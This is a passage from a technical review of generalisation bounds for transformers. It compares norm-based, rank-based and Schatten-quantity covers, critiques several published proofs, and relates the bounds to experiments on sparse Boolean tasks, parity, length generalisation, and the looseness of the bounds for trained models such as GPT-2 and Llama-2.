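With width 768, 10,000 sequences and 1,024 tokens, the logarithm falls from 22.8 to 14.0. However, the (1,1)-norm is never smaller than the (2,1)-norm it replaces, and the entropy grows with the square of the norm. Ignoring constants, the new cover is smaller only if the (1,1)-norm is less than 1.28 times the (2,1)-norm, which requires most columns to have little more than one large entry. The identity matrix meets this condition, but for the averaging matrix the (1,1)-norm is 27.7 times the (2,1)-norm, and the entropy rises several hundredfold.

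The gap between the two norms grows with width. If a matrix has operator norm near 1 and entries of similar size, each entry is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the (2,1)-norm is about $d$ and the (1,1)-norm about $d^{3/2}$. Increasing the width from 128 to 768 then multiplies the (2,1)-norm by about 6 and the (1,1)-norm by about 15. Sakai and Imaizumi measured both norms in trained two-block language models and found that both increase with width. A bound that treats $S$ as a constant therefore hides part of its dependence on width.

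Trauger and Tewari also give a cover that keeps the (2,1)-norm but bounds the sum of the absolute values of each token's coordinates. Each token is then a weighted combination of coordinate vectors, so a cover that is accurate on the $d$ coordinate vectors is accurate on every token. This puts the stricter constraint on the inputs instead of the weights, because a token vector of Euclidean length 1 and width 768 can have an absolute sum of 27.7.

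For transformers with several blocks, Trauger and Tewari use their covers in Edelman and colleagues' recursion, so the propagation factors remain and the bound still grows exponentially with depth. Their bounds are also for models with a single output. For predicting a masked word from a vocabulary of $K$ words, Trauger and Tewari multiply the bound by about $\sqrt K$, which is about 220 for 50,000 words.

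They tested the result on strings of zeros and ones, where the label is 1 if most of nine fixed positions hold a one. They trained one attention layer with two heads and width 64 on 300 strings, at lengths from 20 to 200. Neither the sum of the absolute weights nor the largest generalisation gap in five runs showed a trend with length. This agrees with the theorem, but it would agree almost as well with a logarithmic dependence, because the factor $\sqrt{\ln(dnT)}$ in the earlier bound rises by only 9 per cent between lengths 20 and 200.

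### Rank, and the logarithm of the sample size

A matrix of rank $r$ is determined by $r$ perpendicular input directions, $r$ perpendicular output directions and $r$ singular values. Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, covers these parts separately. For a $k\times d$ matrix, they amount to

$$\Big(dr-\tfrac{r(r+1)}2\Big)+\Big(kr-\tfrac{r(r+1)}2\Big)+r=r(d+k-r)$$

free numbers, so the metric entropy is at most

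$$r(d+k-r)\,\ln\frac{C_1Bb}{\varepsilon},$$

where $B$ limits the operator norm and $C_1$ is a fixed constant. A $768\times768$ matrix of rank 64 has 94,208 free numbers, compared with 589,824 at full rank. This cover doesn't depend on the sequence length either.

Truong bounds the entropy in Dudley's integral with this count at fine accuracies and with a norm-based cover at coarse ones, because each gives the smaller entropy there. For a one-block transformer, this removes the factor $\ln n$, so the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

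The improvement starts only when $n$ exceeds roughly the number of free numbers. With fewer examples, the integral stops before it reaches the accuracies at which counting is cheaper. The rank also matters less than one might hope. If there is a limit on the (2,1)-norm as well, the rank enters the final bound only through a logarithm, which takes the place of $\ln n$. (The paper's corollary for rank limits uses $rd/2$ where its own lemma gives $r(2d-r)/2$, but this changes only the constants.)

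### A rate of $1/n$

Even without the $\ln n$ factor, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times the data. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for the rate $1/n$, at which doubling the data would halve the bound. They bound the excess risk, which is the trained model's expected loss minus that of the best model. The excess risk can shrink this fast because fluctuations that affect two models equally cancel when we compare them, whereas the generalisation gap generally can't, because even a single fixed function's measured loss fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$.

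Their tool is the offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty for large values:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sup_{h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma_ih(X_i)-\beta\,h(X_i)^2\big)\right].$$

Here $h(X)$ is the difference in expected loss between a model and the best model at the input $X$. For any single $h$, the average of $\exp\big(2\beta\sum_i(\sigma_ih(X_i)-\beta h(X_i)^2)\big)$ over the signs is at most 1. It follows that for a set of $M$ functions the offset complexity is at most

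$$\frac{\ln M}{2\beta n}.$$

For $M$ functions of size at most $\rho$ and $n$ examples, the ordinary complexity is at most $\rho\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$. With a million functions, 10,000 examples, $\rho=1$ and $\beta=1/2$, this limit is 0.053 and the other is 0.0014.

For deep transformers, Li and colleagues conclude that the expected excess risk over the best model in the class is at most of order

$$\frac{1+\ln\mathcal N(\delta_0)}n+\delta_0,$$

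where $\mathcal N(\delta_0)$ is the covering number at accuracy $\delta_0$. They assume limits on the operator norms, the inputs and the target, a Lipschitz loss, and a model that exactly minimises the training loss. They present it as an advantage that no further condition on the variance of the loss is necessary.

The result can't hold in that generality. Suppose every input is the same sequence, and the label $y$ is $1$ with probability $\frac12+\frac1{2\sqrt n}$ and $-1$ otherwise. The loss is $|y-f(x)|$, which the assumptions allow, and the transformers in the class can output any value in $[-a,a]$, with $a\le1$. The best output is $a$, but training gives $-a$ whenever $-1$ is the more common label in the sample. This happens for about 16 per cent of samples and adds $2a/\sqrt n$ to the risk each time. The expected excess risk is therefore about $0.3a/\sqrt n$, even though the covering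 number is tiny. A rate of $1/n$ needs a loss with curvature, such as squared error, and generally also a class that contains the true function.

The explicit version for (1,1)-norms has a separate problem because it takes a logarithm twice. The underlying lemma gives a metric entropy (the logarithm of a covering number) of the form $K^2/\delta_0^2$, but the theorem uses $\ln(K^2/\delta_0^2)$ instead. With the entropy itself, the bound is of order $K^2/(n\delta_0^2)+\delta_0$, which shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$ at the best $\delta_0$. Chaining could improve this to about $1/\sqrt n$, but not to $1/n$.

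The limited-rank version assumes an entropy of order $r\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, without the width factor in Truong's count. This is too small, because even rank-1 matrices can send a given token to any point in a $d$-dimensional ball, which takes an entropy of at least $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Restoring the factor preserves the $1/n$ rate for squared error, but the numerator becomes a parameter count. Twelve blocks with three matrices each, of width 768 and rank 64, have 3.4 million free parameters, so the bound needs at least several million independent sequences, before constants and logarithms.

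### Trading depth against width

Truong notes that trained weight matrices typically have full rank, though many of their singular values may be small. Keeping only the $r$ largest singular values of a matrix changes its output for a token of Euclidean norm $b$ by at most $b\,\sigma_{r+1}$. In a deep network, later blocks can amplify that change, so whether a singular value is negligible depends on the depth. Sakai and Imaizumi prove a theorem based on this idea for transformers of any depth.

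They split each matrix at a threshold $\tau$. Write $Q_p$ for the Schatten quantity with index $p$. Every singular value above $\tau$ contributes more than $\tau^p$ to $Q_p$, so there are at most $Q_p/\tau^p$ of them. The part of the matrix with these singular values has low rank, and covering it takes an entropy of about $2d\,Q_p/\tau^p$. The remaining tail has a Frobenius norm of at most $\tau\sqrt d$, so its (2,1)-norm is at most $\tau d$, and a norm-based cover takes about $\tau^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$. A lower threshold makes the first part more expensive and the tail cheaper. At the best threshold, the total is of order

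$$\frac{Q_p^{\,2/(p+2)}\;d^{\,(2p+2)/(p+2)}}{\varepsilon^{\,2p/(p+2)}},$$

apart from logarithms. At $p=0$ this is the rank times the width.

The new cover weakens the dependence on depth because its entropy grows more slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The generalisation bound grows as the square root of the entropy. That square root is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for the earlier norm-based cover and to $\varepsilon^{-p/(p+2)}$ for the new one. If $L$ later blocks can amplify an error by a factor of $C^L$, the bound grows by the same factor with the earlier cover, but only by $C^{Lp/(p+2)}$ with the new one. For $C=5$ and $L=11$, the factor is about 49 million with the earlier cover. With the new one, it is about 7,000 at $p=2$, 370 at $p=1$ and 1 at $p=0$.

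The main theorem bounds the gap, up to smaller terms, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(nT)}n}\;\sum_{W}\;\min_{0\le p\le2}\;Q_p(W)^{\frac1{p+2}}\,(C^LL)^{\frac p{p+2}}\,d^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}},$$

where the sum runs over all $3L$ weight matrices. Each matrix has its own index $p$, and we can choose it after training. To allow this, Sakai and Imaizumi place a fine grid on the interval from 0 to 2 and apply a union bound over the grid points and over ranges of $Q_p$, as in the peeling argument. This adds a term of order $L\ln(L+\ln d)$ next to $\ln(1/\delta)$. For 12 blocks of width 768 it is about 35, compared with 3 for $\delta=0.05$.

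The theorem leaves the choice of index free, so its bound at $p=0$ grows in proportion to $L$, whereas the version with a single index fixed in advance grows as $\sqrt L$. Both versions also omit the logarithm of $C^L$ discussed in the previous section.

If we know the matrices' Frobenius norms and use $p=2$, the bound also grows faster with width than Edelman and colleagues' bound, because it contains $d^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt d$. At width 768 this factor is 5.3 times larger. Edelman and colleagues' bound can therefore be smaller for a shallow network, or for one whose propagation factor is at most 1.

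### When does a positive index pay?

We can work out from the formula when rank beats every other choice. For a matrix of full rank, the term at $p=0$ equals $d$. Dividing the term at a positive $p$ by $d$ shows that $p=0$ gives the smallest value exactly when

$$C^LL\times(\text{geometric mean of the singular values})\ge1.$$

If a $768\times768$ matrix has singular values $1,\frac12,\frac13,\dots,\frac1{768}$, their geometric mean is about 1/284. In a network of 12 blocks, a propagation factor of 1.31 is then enough to make $p=0$ the best choice, even though the singular values fall quickly. Sakai and Imaizumi reach a similar conclusion for singular values that fall as a power of their position, where a positive $p$ helps only if $C^LL$ grows more slowly with width than the smallest singular value shrinks.

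### The test on BERT models

Sakai and Imaizumi evaluated the leading factors of their bound and of Edelman and colleagues' bound on the BERT Miniatures, 24 small trained versions of Google's language model BERT with 2 to 12 blocks and widths of 128 to 768. BERT differs from the theorem's simplified model, so they computed proxies that account for its several attention heads and two feed-forward matrices per block but ignore the other differences and all constants and logarithms. They compared only how fast the proxies grow, dividing each curve by its value for the smallest model.

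The proxy for the new bound grew more slowly with depth and width, but the best index was $p=0$ for every matrix in every model. The proxy's terms rose as $p$ moved away from zero, most steeply in the early blocks, where an error has the most blocks left to pass through. Each head's attention matrices have rank at most 64, which favours $p=0$. The feed-forward matrices have no such limit, but any gain from their singular values was smaller than the penalty for depth and width.

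This choice removes the norms from the result. At $p=0$ the proxy depends only on ranks and dimensions, and if every matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, we can calculate it without looking at the weights:

$$L\Big(\frac{d^{3/2}}4+2d\Big)+\sqrt L.$$

An untrained network with random weights, or one trained on random labels, would have the same value. The slower growth therefore comes from the formulas, since the new proxy is nearly proportional to $L$ while the older one contains a product of norms over the blocks. The test shows that the older bound worsens quickly in trained models, but not that training produces weights with a favourable spectrum.

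For 12 blocks of width 768 the proxy is about 82,000, so the bound falls below 1 only with more than 6.8 billion sequences, even if we ignore constants and logarithms. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the absolute bounds to be vacuous at this scale. Much of the 82,000 comes from the freedom to choose a separate index for each matrix, which these models don't use. If we fix $p=0$ for all matrices in advance and combine the terms as in the common-index version, the factor is about 5,300, and the same calculation requires 28 million sequences.

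### The effective rank of attention

Dhingra (2025), in *Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets*, claims a non-vacuous bound based on a different rank, the effective rank of the attention weights $A$ produced by the softmax for each input. This is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values of $A$ after they are divided by their sum. It is 1 if every token attends to the sequence in the same way, and $T$ if every token attends only to itself. The claimed gap is of order $\sqrt{R\ln n/n}$ if the effective rank is at most $R$ in every layer and for every input. The paper reports no experiment and computes no value for any model.

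The argument doesn't establish the bound for trained weights, which enter it only through an assumed limit on their operator norms. The proof lets the attention matrix of each training example vary separately, although in a transformer all these matrices come from the same $W_{QK}$. Each matrix can therefore be chosen to suit its own random sign, so the signs no longer cancel, just as in the class of birthday rules that could treat every student separately. Combining the proof's inequalities gives a constant times $\sqrt R$, which doesn't shrink with more data. The next line includes a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ that no step in the proof produces.

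The two-token example from the previous section contradicts the statement, so it cannot be proved. In that example the attention matrix is $2\times2$, so its effective rank is at most 2, and all operator norms are at most 1. But the Rademacher complexity is at least about $0.07\sqrt{d/n}$, which exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{2\ln n/n}$ when the network is wide enough and $n$ is of order $d^2$. A low effective rank limits what attention does on one input, but not how many different functions $W_{QK}$ can produce across inputs.

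Dhingra also assumes that residual connections don't increase distances. But adding a function with Lipschitz constant 1 to its input can double distances. Truong allows for this when discussing how to extend the rank bounds to deeper networks.

### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out Dhingra's bound and Li and colleagues' norm version because their proofs don't support the stated rates. All rows assume limits on the operator norms, or on other norms that imply such limits. $C$ is the propagation factor, and $S$ and $r$ are the limits on the mixed norm and the rank. The depth and width columns omit constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of $C^L$.

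| Bound | Further limits on the weights | Sequence length | Depth | Width | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | (2,1)-norm at most $S$ | logarithmic | $C^LL^{3/2}$ | through $S$, up to $d$ | $\ln n/\sqrt n$ |
| Trauger and Tewari | (1,1)-norm at most $S$ | none | $C^LL^{3/2}$ | through $S$, up to $d^{3/2}$ | $\ln n/\sqrt n$ |
| Truong | (2,1)-norm at most $S$, rank at most $r$ | none | one block only | through $S$, up to $d$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
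| Li and colleagues, excess risk, width factor restored | rank at most $r$ | none | $L$ | $rd$ | $1/n$, for squared error with the true function in the class |
| Sakai and Imaizumi, index chosen after training | none | logarithmic | $C^{Lp/(p+2)}L^{(2p+2)/(p+2)}$ | $Q_p^{1/(p+2)}d^{(p+1)/(p+2)}$ | $1/\sqrt n$, with logarithms |
| Sakai and Imaizumi, $p=0$ fixed in advance | rank at most $r$ | logarithmic | $\sqrt L$ | $\sqrt{rd}$ | $1/\sqrt n$, with logarithms |
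| Bai and colleagues | none | none | $\sqrt L$ | $d$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |

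## What do norm bounds predict correctly about what transformers learn?

Norm bounds predict that a transformer needs relatively few examples to learn a function that depends on only a few tokens in a long sequence, and experiments on such functions support this. The bounds don't predict whether training will find a suitable solution, or whether the trained model will work on sequences longer than those in its training data.

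### How a head picks out a few positions

Edelman and colleagues call the mechanism sparse variable creation. One attention head extracts the few tokens that matter and passes on a summary of them. Suppose the input is a string of $T$ bits and the label depends only on the bits at $s$ fixed positions. Each token vector encodes a position and its bit. The network reads its answer from a designated token, which has an attention score of $\gamma$ with each relevant position and 0 with the others. The irrelevant positions then receive a total weight of

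$$\varepsilon=\frac{T-s}{s\,e^{\gamma}+T-s}\le\frac{T-s}{s\,e^{\gamma}}.$$

Let the value matrix read off the bits, and suppose that $k$ of the relevant bits are ones. The head's output then lies between $(1-\varepsilon)k/s$ and $(1-\varepsilon)k/s+\varepsilon$, depending on the irrelevant bits. If $\varepsilon\le 1/(4s)$, the output for $k+1$ ones is always at least $1/(2s)$ higher than the output for $k$ ones. A score of

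$$\gamma=\ln\big(4(T-s)\big)$$

is enough to achieve this. With three relevant positions, $\gamma$ is 7.4 for 400 bits and 8.1 for 800. If the position vectors are coordinate vectors, $W_{QK}$ has only $s$ nonzero entries, each proportional to $\gamma$, so its (2,1)-norm is of order $s\gamma$. Edelman and colleagues treat queries and keys separately, and their construction has query weights with a norm of order $\ln(Ts)$ and other weights with norms of order $s$.

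The feed-forward step turns the head's output into a label. For an AND, which is 1 only if all $s$ bits are ones, the step can output zero up to a threshold and then rise with slope $2s$. A majority vote needs a lower threshold. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, needs a zigzag function with about $s$ bends. In all three cases the weights grow only as a power of $s$.

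The network can determine from the average how many relevant bits equal 1, but not which bits. For an arbitrary function of the $s$ bits, the value matrix can write each relevant bit to its own coordinate, and the feed-forward step can use one unit for each of the $2^s$ possible patterns. The feed-forward norms are then of order $2^s$. Some exponential dependence on $s$ is unavoidable, because a learner can only guess the label of a pattern it has never seen.

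### What the capacity bound predicts

The earlier bound on the metric entropy of a single head grows with the square of the (2,1)-norm of $W_{QK}$ and with $\ln(dnT)$. If we set the norm to $s\gamma$ and keep $s$ fixed, the number of training sequences needed grows at most roughly as the cube of $\ln T$. Edelman and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, which is correct if the norms stay fixed as $T$ increases.

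The table shows the prediction for three relevant positions. The last column is a lower limit on the number of labels any learner needs. There are $\binom T3$ possible sets of positions and each label provides at most one bit of information, so identifying the set takes at least $\log_2\binom T3$ labels.

| Length $T$ | Score $\gamma$ | Sequences needed according to the norm bound, relative to $T=100$ | Labels needed by any learner |
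|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1 | 18 |
| 200 | 6.7 | at most 1.4 | 21 |
| 400 | 7.4 | at most 2.0 | 24 |
| 800 | 8.1 | at most 2.7 | 27 |

Since every learner needs more labels as $T$ grows, even a bound that doesn't contain $T$ explicitly, such as Trauger and Tewari's, must depend on the length indirectly. In this construction the dependence comes from $\gamma$, which increases the weight norms, and from the width, because the network needs a distinguishable vector for each position.

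The prediction also assumes fixed position vectors. Edelman and colleagues point out that if training adjusts these vectors too, the dependence on $T$ can become linear.

### Tests on hidden ANDs and majorities

Edelman and colleagues trained transformers to compute the AND of three hidden positions in strings of 100 to 800 bits. They did 50 runs for each combination of length and sample size, and counted a run as successful if its validation accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than the length. The training loss fell nearly to zero in every run, but at length $T=400$, networks trained on 100 strings overfitted, while networks trained on 200 strings learned the AND.

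The result agrees with the norm bound but can't confirm its exact form. Between lengths of 100 and 800, the bound allows a 2.7-fold increase in the number of examples, and growth proportional to $\sqrt T$ would give a similar increase of 2.8-fold. The theorem also leaves out constants, so it predicts how the number of examples needed grows with length but not that 200 strings are enough.

Trauger and Tewari simulated a majority vote over nine positions, with 300 training strings at each length. Neither the generalisation gap nor the sum of the absolute weights showed a trend as the strings got longer, and the best accuracy levelled off. They trained each network for 200,000 epochs, because the networks needed that long to start overfitting on longer strings, and then measured its best epoch on 10,000 validation strings.

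This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The gap is measured at the best epoch, so it excludes any later overfitting. The plots show the largest gap and the highest accuracy at each length, which may come from different runs. The construction above requires $\gamma$ to rise from 3.8 to 6.6 between lengths 20 and 200, but this changes so few entries that it could easily go unnoticed in a sum over thousands of weights.

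### When the relevant positions change

The relevant positions in these tests were the same for every string. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where they vary. Each of the $T$ tokens contains a vector of $d$ numbers and a list of $q$ positions, and the target for that token is a function $g$ of the vectors at the listed positions. With $q=1$, a token might list position 17, and its target would be a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in token 17's vector.

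They prove that a one-layer transformer with $q$ heads and a limit on the overall norm of its weights can learn this task. Its expected squared error exceeds the error in approximating $g$ by at most a term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{mq(d+q)+q^3+qd^2}{n}},$$

apart from logarithms and a factor that clipping the outputs removes. Here $m$ is the number of hidden units needed to approximate $g$. The length $T$ appears only in the logarithms.

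A feed-forward network with a fully connected first layer needs far more data, even if every token lists the same position. For $q=1$ and a linear $g$, its error is at least $1-n/(Td)$, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. With weight decay, the rows of the trained first layer are combinations of the $n$ training inputs, so the network learns nothing about the other $Td-n$ directions, however wide it is. With 100 tokens of 10 numbers each, the error after 500 examples is at least 0.5.

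Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step and store what they have read in a hidden state. A later token may depend on any earlier one, so the state must store them all. If the norm of the state vector is bounded, the states for different inputs lie close together, and the weights that read the state must be large enough to separate them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the operator norm of these weights must grow at least as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. They also show that the minimum-norm recurrent network needs a number of examples that grows as a power of $T$. In this case, the norm a task requires helps explain why one architecture needs more data than another.

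Their experiments agree with this ranking. Both rival architectures needed many more examples as the sequences got longer, while the number that transformers needed grew only mildly. When every token listed the same position, recurrent networks came close to transformers. Training a transformer at $T=100$ also produced query-key weights that matched the theoretical construction.

However, parameter-counting bounds also predict that a transformer depends only mildly on length. Apart from logarithms, the numerator of the error term is the number of weights in the network, which depends little on length because attention applies the same weights at every position. Norm bounds differ more from parameter counting when a network learns from fewer examples than it has weights, as Trauger and Tewari's did.

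### Parity: few examples, but a hard search

Parity is an example of a problem where a low-norm solution can exist and still be hard to find. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies predicting the parity of $s$ hidden bits in a random string of $T$ bits. About $s\ln T$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden bits. With three hidden bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. A wrong set agrees with $n$ random examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so after 21 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is below 1 per cent.

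The right set is harder to find for a parity than for an AND. In an AND of three fair bits, the label is 1 with probability 1/8, which rises to 1/4 if one relevant bit is 1 and falls to 0 if it is 0, so each relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own. In a parity of three fair bits, knowing two of them still leaves the label at 50:50, so a partly correct guess at the set predicts no better than chance. Any method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient training does, needs on the order of $T^s$ averages to find the set for a parity. Without label noise, solving a system of linear equations finds the positions quickly, but gradient training doesn't do this.

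In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, no transformer learned parity at lengths above 50, although transformers learned the AND at lengths up to 800. But Barak and colleagues trained small transformers to compute parities of up to four bits in strings of up to 30. For each setting, with batches of at least 16 examples, at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for most of training and then rose abruptly. For simpler networks, Barak and colleagues trace this abrupt rise to a small signal in the gradient that favours the relevant positions and that training gradually amplifies.

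A sufficiently accurate gradient reveals this signal in one step. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with two heads can learn a sparse XOR (parity) in a single gradient step. The proof uses the gradient averaged over all possible inputs and fixes the output function in advance. In practice, that average has to be estimated from examples. Barak and colleagues' theorem for two-layer networks requires few steps, but its batch size grows as $T^{O(s)}$, so the search needs large batches instead of many steps.

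None of this contradicts the norm bounds, which limit the gap between training and expected loss. If training never gets beyond chance, both losses are high and the gap is small. If the network memorises the training strings, the bound can still hold because the memorising network may have large weights. The sample-size prediction applies to the model with the lowest training loss in a bounded class, which gradient training may not find.

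### Longer sequences than in training

If a bound doesn't depend on the sequence length $T$, the number of training examples it requires is about the same for sequences of length 1,000 as for sequences of length 50, provided the norms are the same. The bound doesn't cover length generalisation, which is the ability of a model trained at length 50 to work at length 1,000, because the longer sequences come from a different distribution than the training data.

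The AND construction shows how it can fail. With three relevant positions, $\gamma=\ln188$ is enough at length 50. If we keep the weights, and therefore $\gamma$, fixed and lengthen the string, the head's output becomes less and less reliable, because the irrelevant positions receive 8 per cent of the attention at length 50, 21 per cent at 150 and 47 per cent at 500.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. They ask which functions a transformer can extend to longer inputs. In their idealised procedure, the learner sees a function's correct outputs on all inputs up to length $n/2$. Among the transformers of context length $n$ that reproduce these outputs, the learner picks one that nearly minimises a complexity penalty. The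 penalty includes operator norms as well as depth, number of heads, numerical precision and the rank of the value matrices. A further term discourages attention between distant positions that never appear together in training.

Huang and colleagues prove that for a certain class of functions this procedure gives the correct output at all lengths up to $n$ once $n$ is large enough. The penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and as $n$ grows, each wrong one eventually makes a mistake on some training length and is ruled out. The theorem doesn't estimate how large $n$ must be, and it doesn't cover gradient-based training or training on limited samples.

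The class includes majority and copying strings that have no repeated symbols. It excludes copying arbitrary strings, because functions in the class can pass only an amount of information that grows as $\ln T$ from the first half of the input to the second. It also excludes the parity of a whole string, though it includes the parity of a few fixed positions.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. The results matched the predictions on eight algorithmic tasks. Among 17 simple formal languages, the transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 in the class and failed on the other four. Lengths 101 to 150 are the cleaner test, because the experimenters chose the network settings partly by performance at lengths below 100.

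Huang and colleagues report that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, had performed well on all 17 languages in earlier experiments. But in Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' task, recurrent networks need many more examples than transformers to retrieve tokens from long sequences.

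## How loose are the bounds for trained transformers, and does forcing the norms down help?

For a 12-block network, the norm-based bounds require more than $10^{16}$ training sequences if every operator norm is 1, and more than $10^{60}$ if attention is as sharp as in trained models. Keeping the norms small during training makes networks more stable and, in one small experiment, more robust to adversarial inputs, but there is little evidence so far that it narrows the generalisation gap.

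### Sequences needed for 12 blocks

Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds of Edelman and colleagues and of Trauger and Tewari on the generalisation gap are $C^LL^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ times a mixed norm, where $C=\lambda B_MB_V(1+4B_{QK})$ is the propagation factor of one block. Even if we also drop $L^{3/2}$ and set the mixed norm to 1, its lowest value for a matrix of operator norm 1, the bounds fall below 1 only if $n$ exceeds $C^{2L}$.

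| All operator norms | Softmax lemma | Factor per block | Factor over 12 blocks | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | 5 | $2.4\times10^8$ | $6\times10^{16}$ |
| 1 | sharper | 3 | $5.3\times10^5$ | $3\times10^{11}$ |
| 2 | original | 36 | $4.7\times10^{18}$ | $2\times10^{37}$ |
| 2 | sharper | 20 | $4.1\times10^{15}$ | $2\times10^{31}$ |

For comparison, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) cites a replication of GPT-2 that trained on 8.9 billion tokens, or about 8.7 million sequences of 1,024 tokens.

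When the norms are exactly 1, the product of the factors stays below 16 at any depth, as shown earlier. But that argument fails for larger norms and for networks with residual connections, which include nearly all working transformers.

### Attention scores in trained models

Trained models also use a different scale from the theorems. Emadi (2026), in *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, points out that normalisation layers give token vectors a length of about $\sqrt d$, not 1. The model then divides each score by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the width of an attention head. No score can therefore exceed

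$$\|W_QW_K^\top\|_2\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

and this is the quantity that corresponds to $B_{QK}$ in the theorems. GPT-2 XL has $d=1600$ and $d_h=64$, so a query-key matrix of operator norm 1 already gives $B_{QK}=200$. With $B_V=B_M=1$, the propagation factor is 801 instead of 5.

Emadi wanted this limit to store attention scores in an 8-bit format whose largest value is 448. The method divides each layer's scores by a number proportional to the layer's limit. Emadi recorded the largest score after this division in four trained models, and from that we can calculate the largest original score as a share of the limit.

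We can use these shares to estimate the limits. If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on one of 1,024 tokens, some other token must have a score at least $\ln(9\times1023)\approx9.1$ lower, so one of the two scores has an absolute value of at least 4.6. If GPT-2 XL has such a head, the limit in that head's layer is at least $4.6/0.027\approx170$. The last column below uses this value for $B_{QK}$ in 12 blocks and sets the other norms to 1.

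| Model | Largest score, share of the limit | Limit, at least | Factor over 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2.7% | 170 | $10^{34}$ |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 210 | $10^{35}$ |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.02% | 22,000 | $10^{59}$ |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.006% | 82,000 | $10^{66}$ |

Squaring the last column gives $10^{68}$ to $10^{132}$ sequences. These figures are rough because Emadi computes one norm for all the heads in a layer and finds that it varies up to tenfold between layers. The real models also have 32 to 80 blocks, which would make the figures far larger.

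### Worst cases that don't coincide

The proof assumes that the error entering each block points in the direction that the block stretches most, and that attention is most sensitive there. If each of 12 blocks amplifies errors by half the permitted factor, the bound is 4,096 times too large.

The table shows how far a single step, the attention score, stays from its worst case. A score reaches its limit only if both token vectors line up with the top singular vectors of $W_{QK}$, which random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost never do. Emadi calculates that if token directions were random, the chance of any score in a 1,024-token sequence exceeding 7.4 per cent of the limit in GPT-2 XL would be at most one in a million. For Llama-2-70B, the corresponding threshold is 1.8 per cent.

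In the first layer of Mistral-7B, the part of a real token vector that affects the key matrix's output has 3.7 times the squared length expected for a random vector. In the last eight layers, the ratio is about 1.4. The largest scores in the table are still below Emadi's thresholds for all four models.

Such a loose limit can reduce a model's accuracy. When Emadi fine-tuned Llama-2-13B with the cautious scaling, the scores used only 0.5 per cent of the 8-bit range. Accuracy on a test of science and technology questions was 28.7 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for the standard method. After Emadi reset the scale using scores observed over 100 training steps, accuracy rose to 32.7 per cent.

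Residual connections make the bounds looser because adding back the input raises each step's worst-case factor by 1, although the copied input doesn't amplify error by itself. If all norms equal 1, the factor is 6 for the attention step and 2 for the feed-forward step, which gives 12 for a block and about $9\times10^{12}$ for 12 blocks. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the error from each step points in the same direction as the error it adds to.

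Newhouse and colleagues adopt a remedy from earlier work, which replaces the sum by a weighted average:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. A block with factor 5 then contributes only $1+4/N$. For 12 layers the product is 32 instead of 240 million, and it stays below $e^4\approx55$ at any depth. The catch is that attention has a small factor only while the token vectors stay short, and Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high accuracy without letting them grow.

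### Normalisation makes the size of the weights arbitrary

Let $h_\ell$ be a token's vector after $\ell$ steps. In many current language models, each step reads a normalised copy of the vectors and adds its result to them:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(\mathcal N(h_{\ell-1})).$$

Here $\mathcal N$ rescales every token vector to the same length. The last matrix in each step writes the result into the running sum, called the residual stream. This is the output matrix in attention and the second weight matrix, or down-projection, in the feed-forward step.

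Multiplying all of these writing matrices, and the vectors that form $h_0$, by the same positive number $a$ changes the starting vector to $ah_0$. Because $\mathcal N(ah_0)=\mathcal N(h_0)$, the first step receives the same input and produces an output $a$ times as large, so $h_1$ becomes $ah_1$. The same happens at every later step. The model normalises the final vector before the readout, so its predictions stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

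The propagation factor of a block is proportional to the norms of two such matrices, so scaling each matrix by $a$ multiplies the bound for 12 blocks by $a^{24}$. With $a=10$, the bound rises by a factor of $10^{24}$ and the number of sequences needed by $10^{48}$, although the model still computes the same function. A parameter-counting bound would barely change, because the same scaling adds only about 55 to a logarithm.

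With $a=1/10$, the bound would fall by a factor of $10^{24}$. We could make the bound as small as we liked for any network by decreasing $a$, even for a network that had memorised random labels. The formula therefore can't be a valid bound for networks with true normalisation. The published theorems are consistent because their normalisation $\Pi$ leaves short vectors unchanged, so shrinking the weights changes the function.

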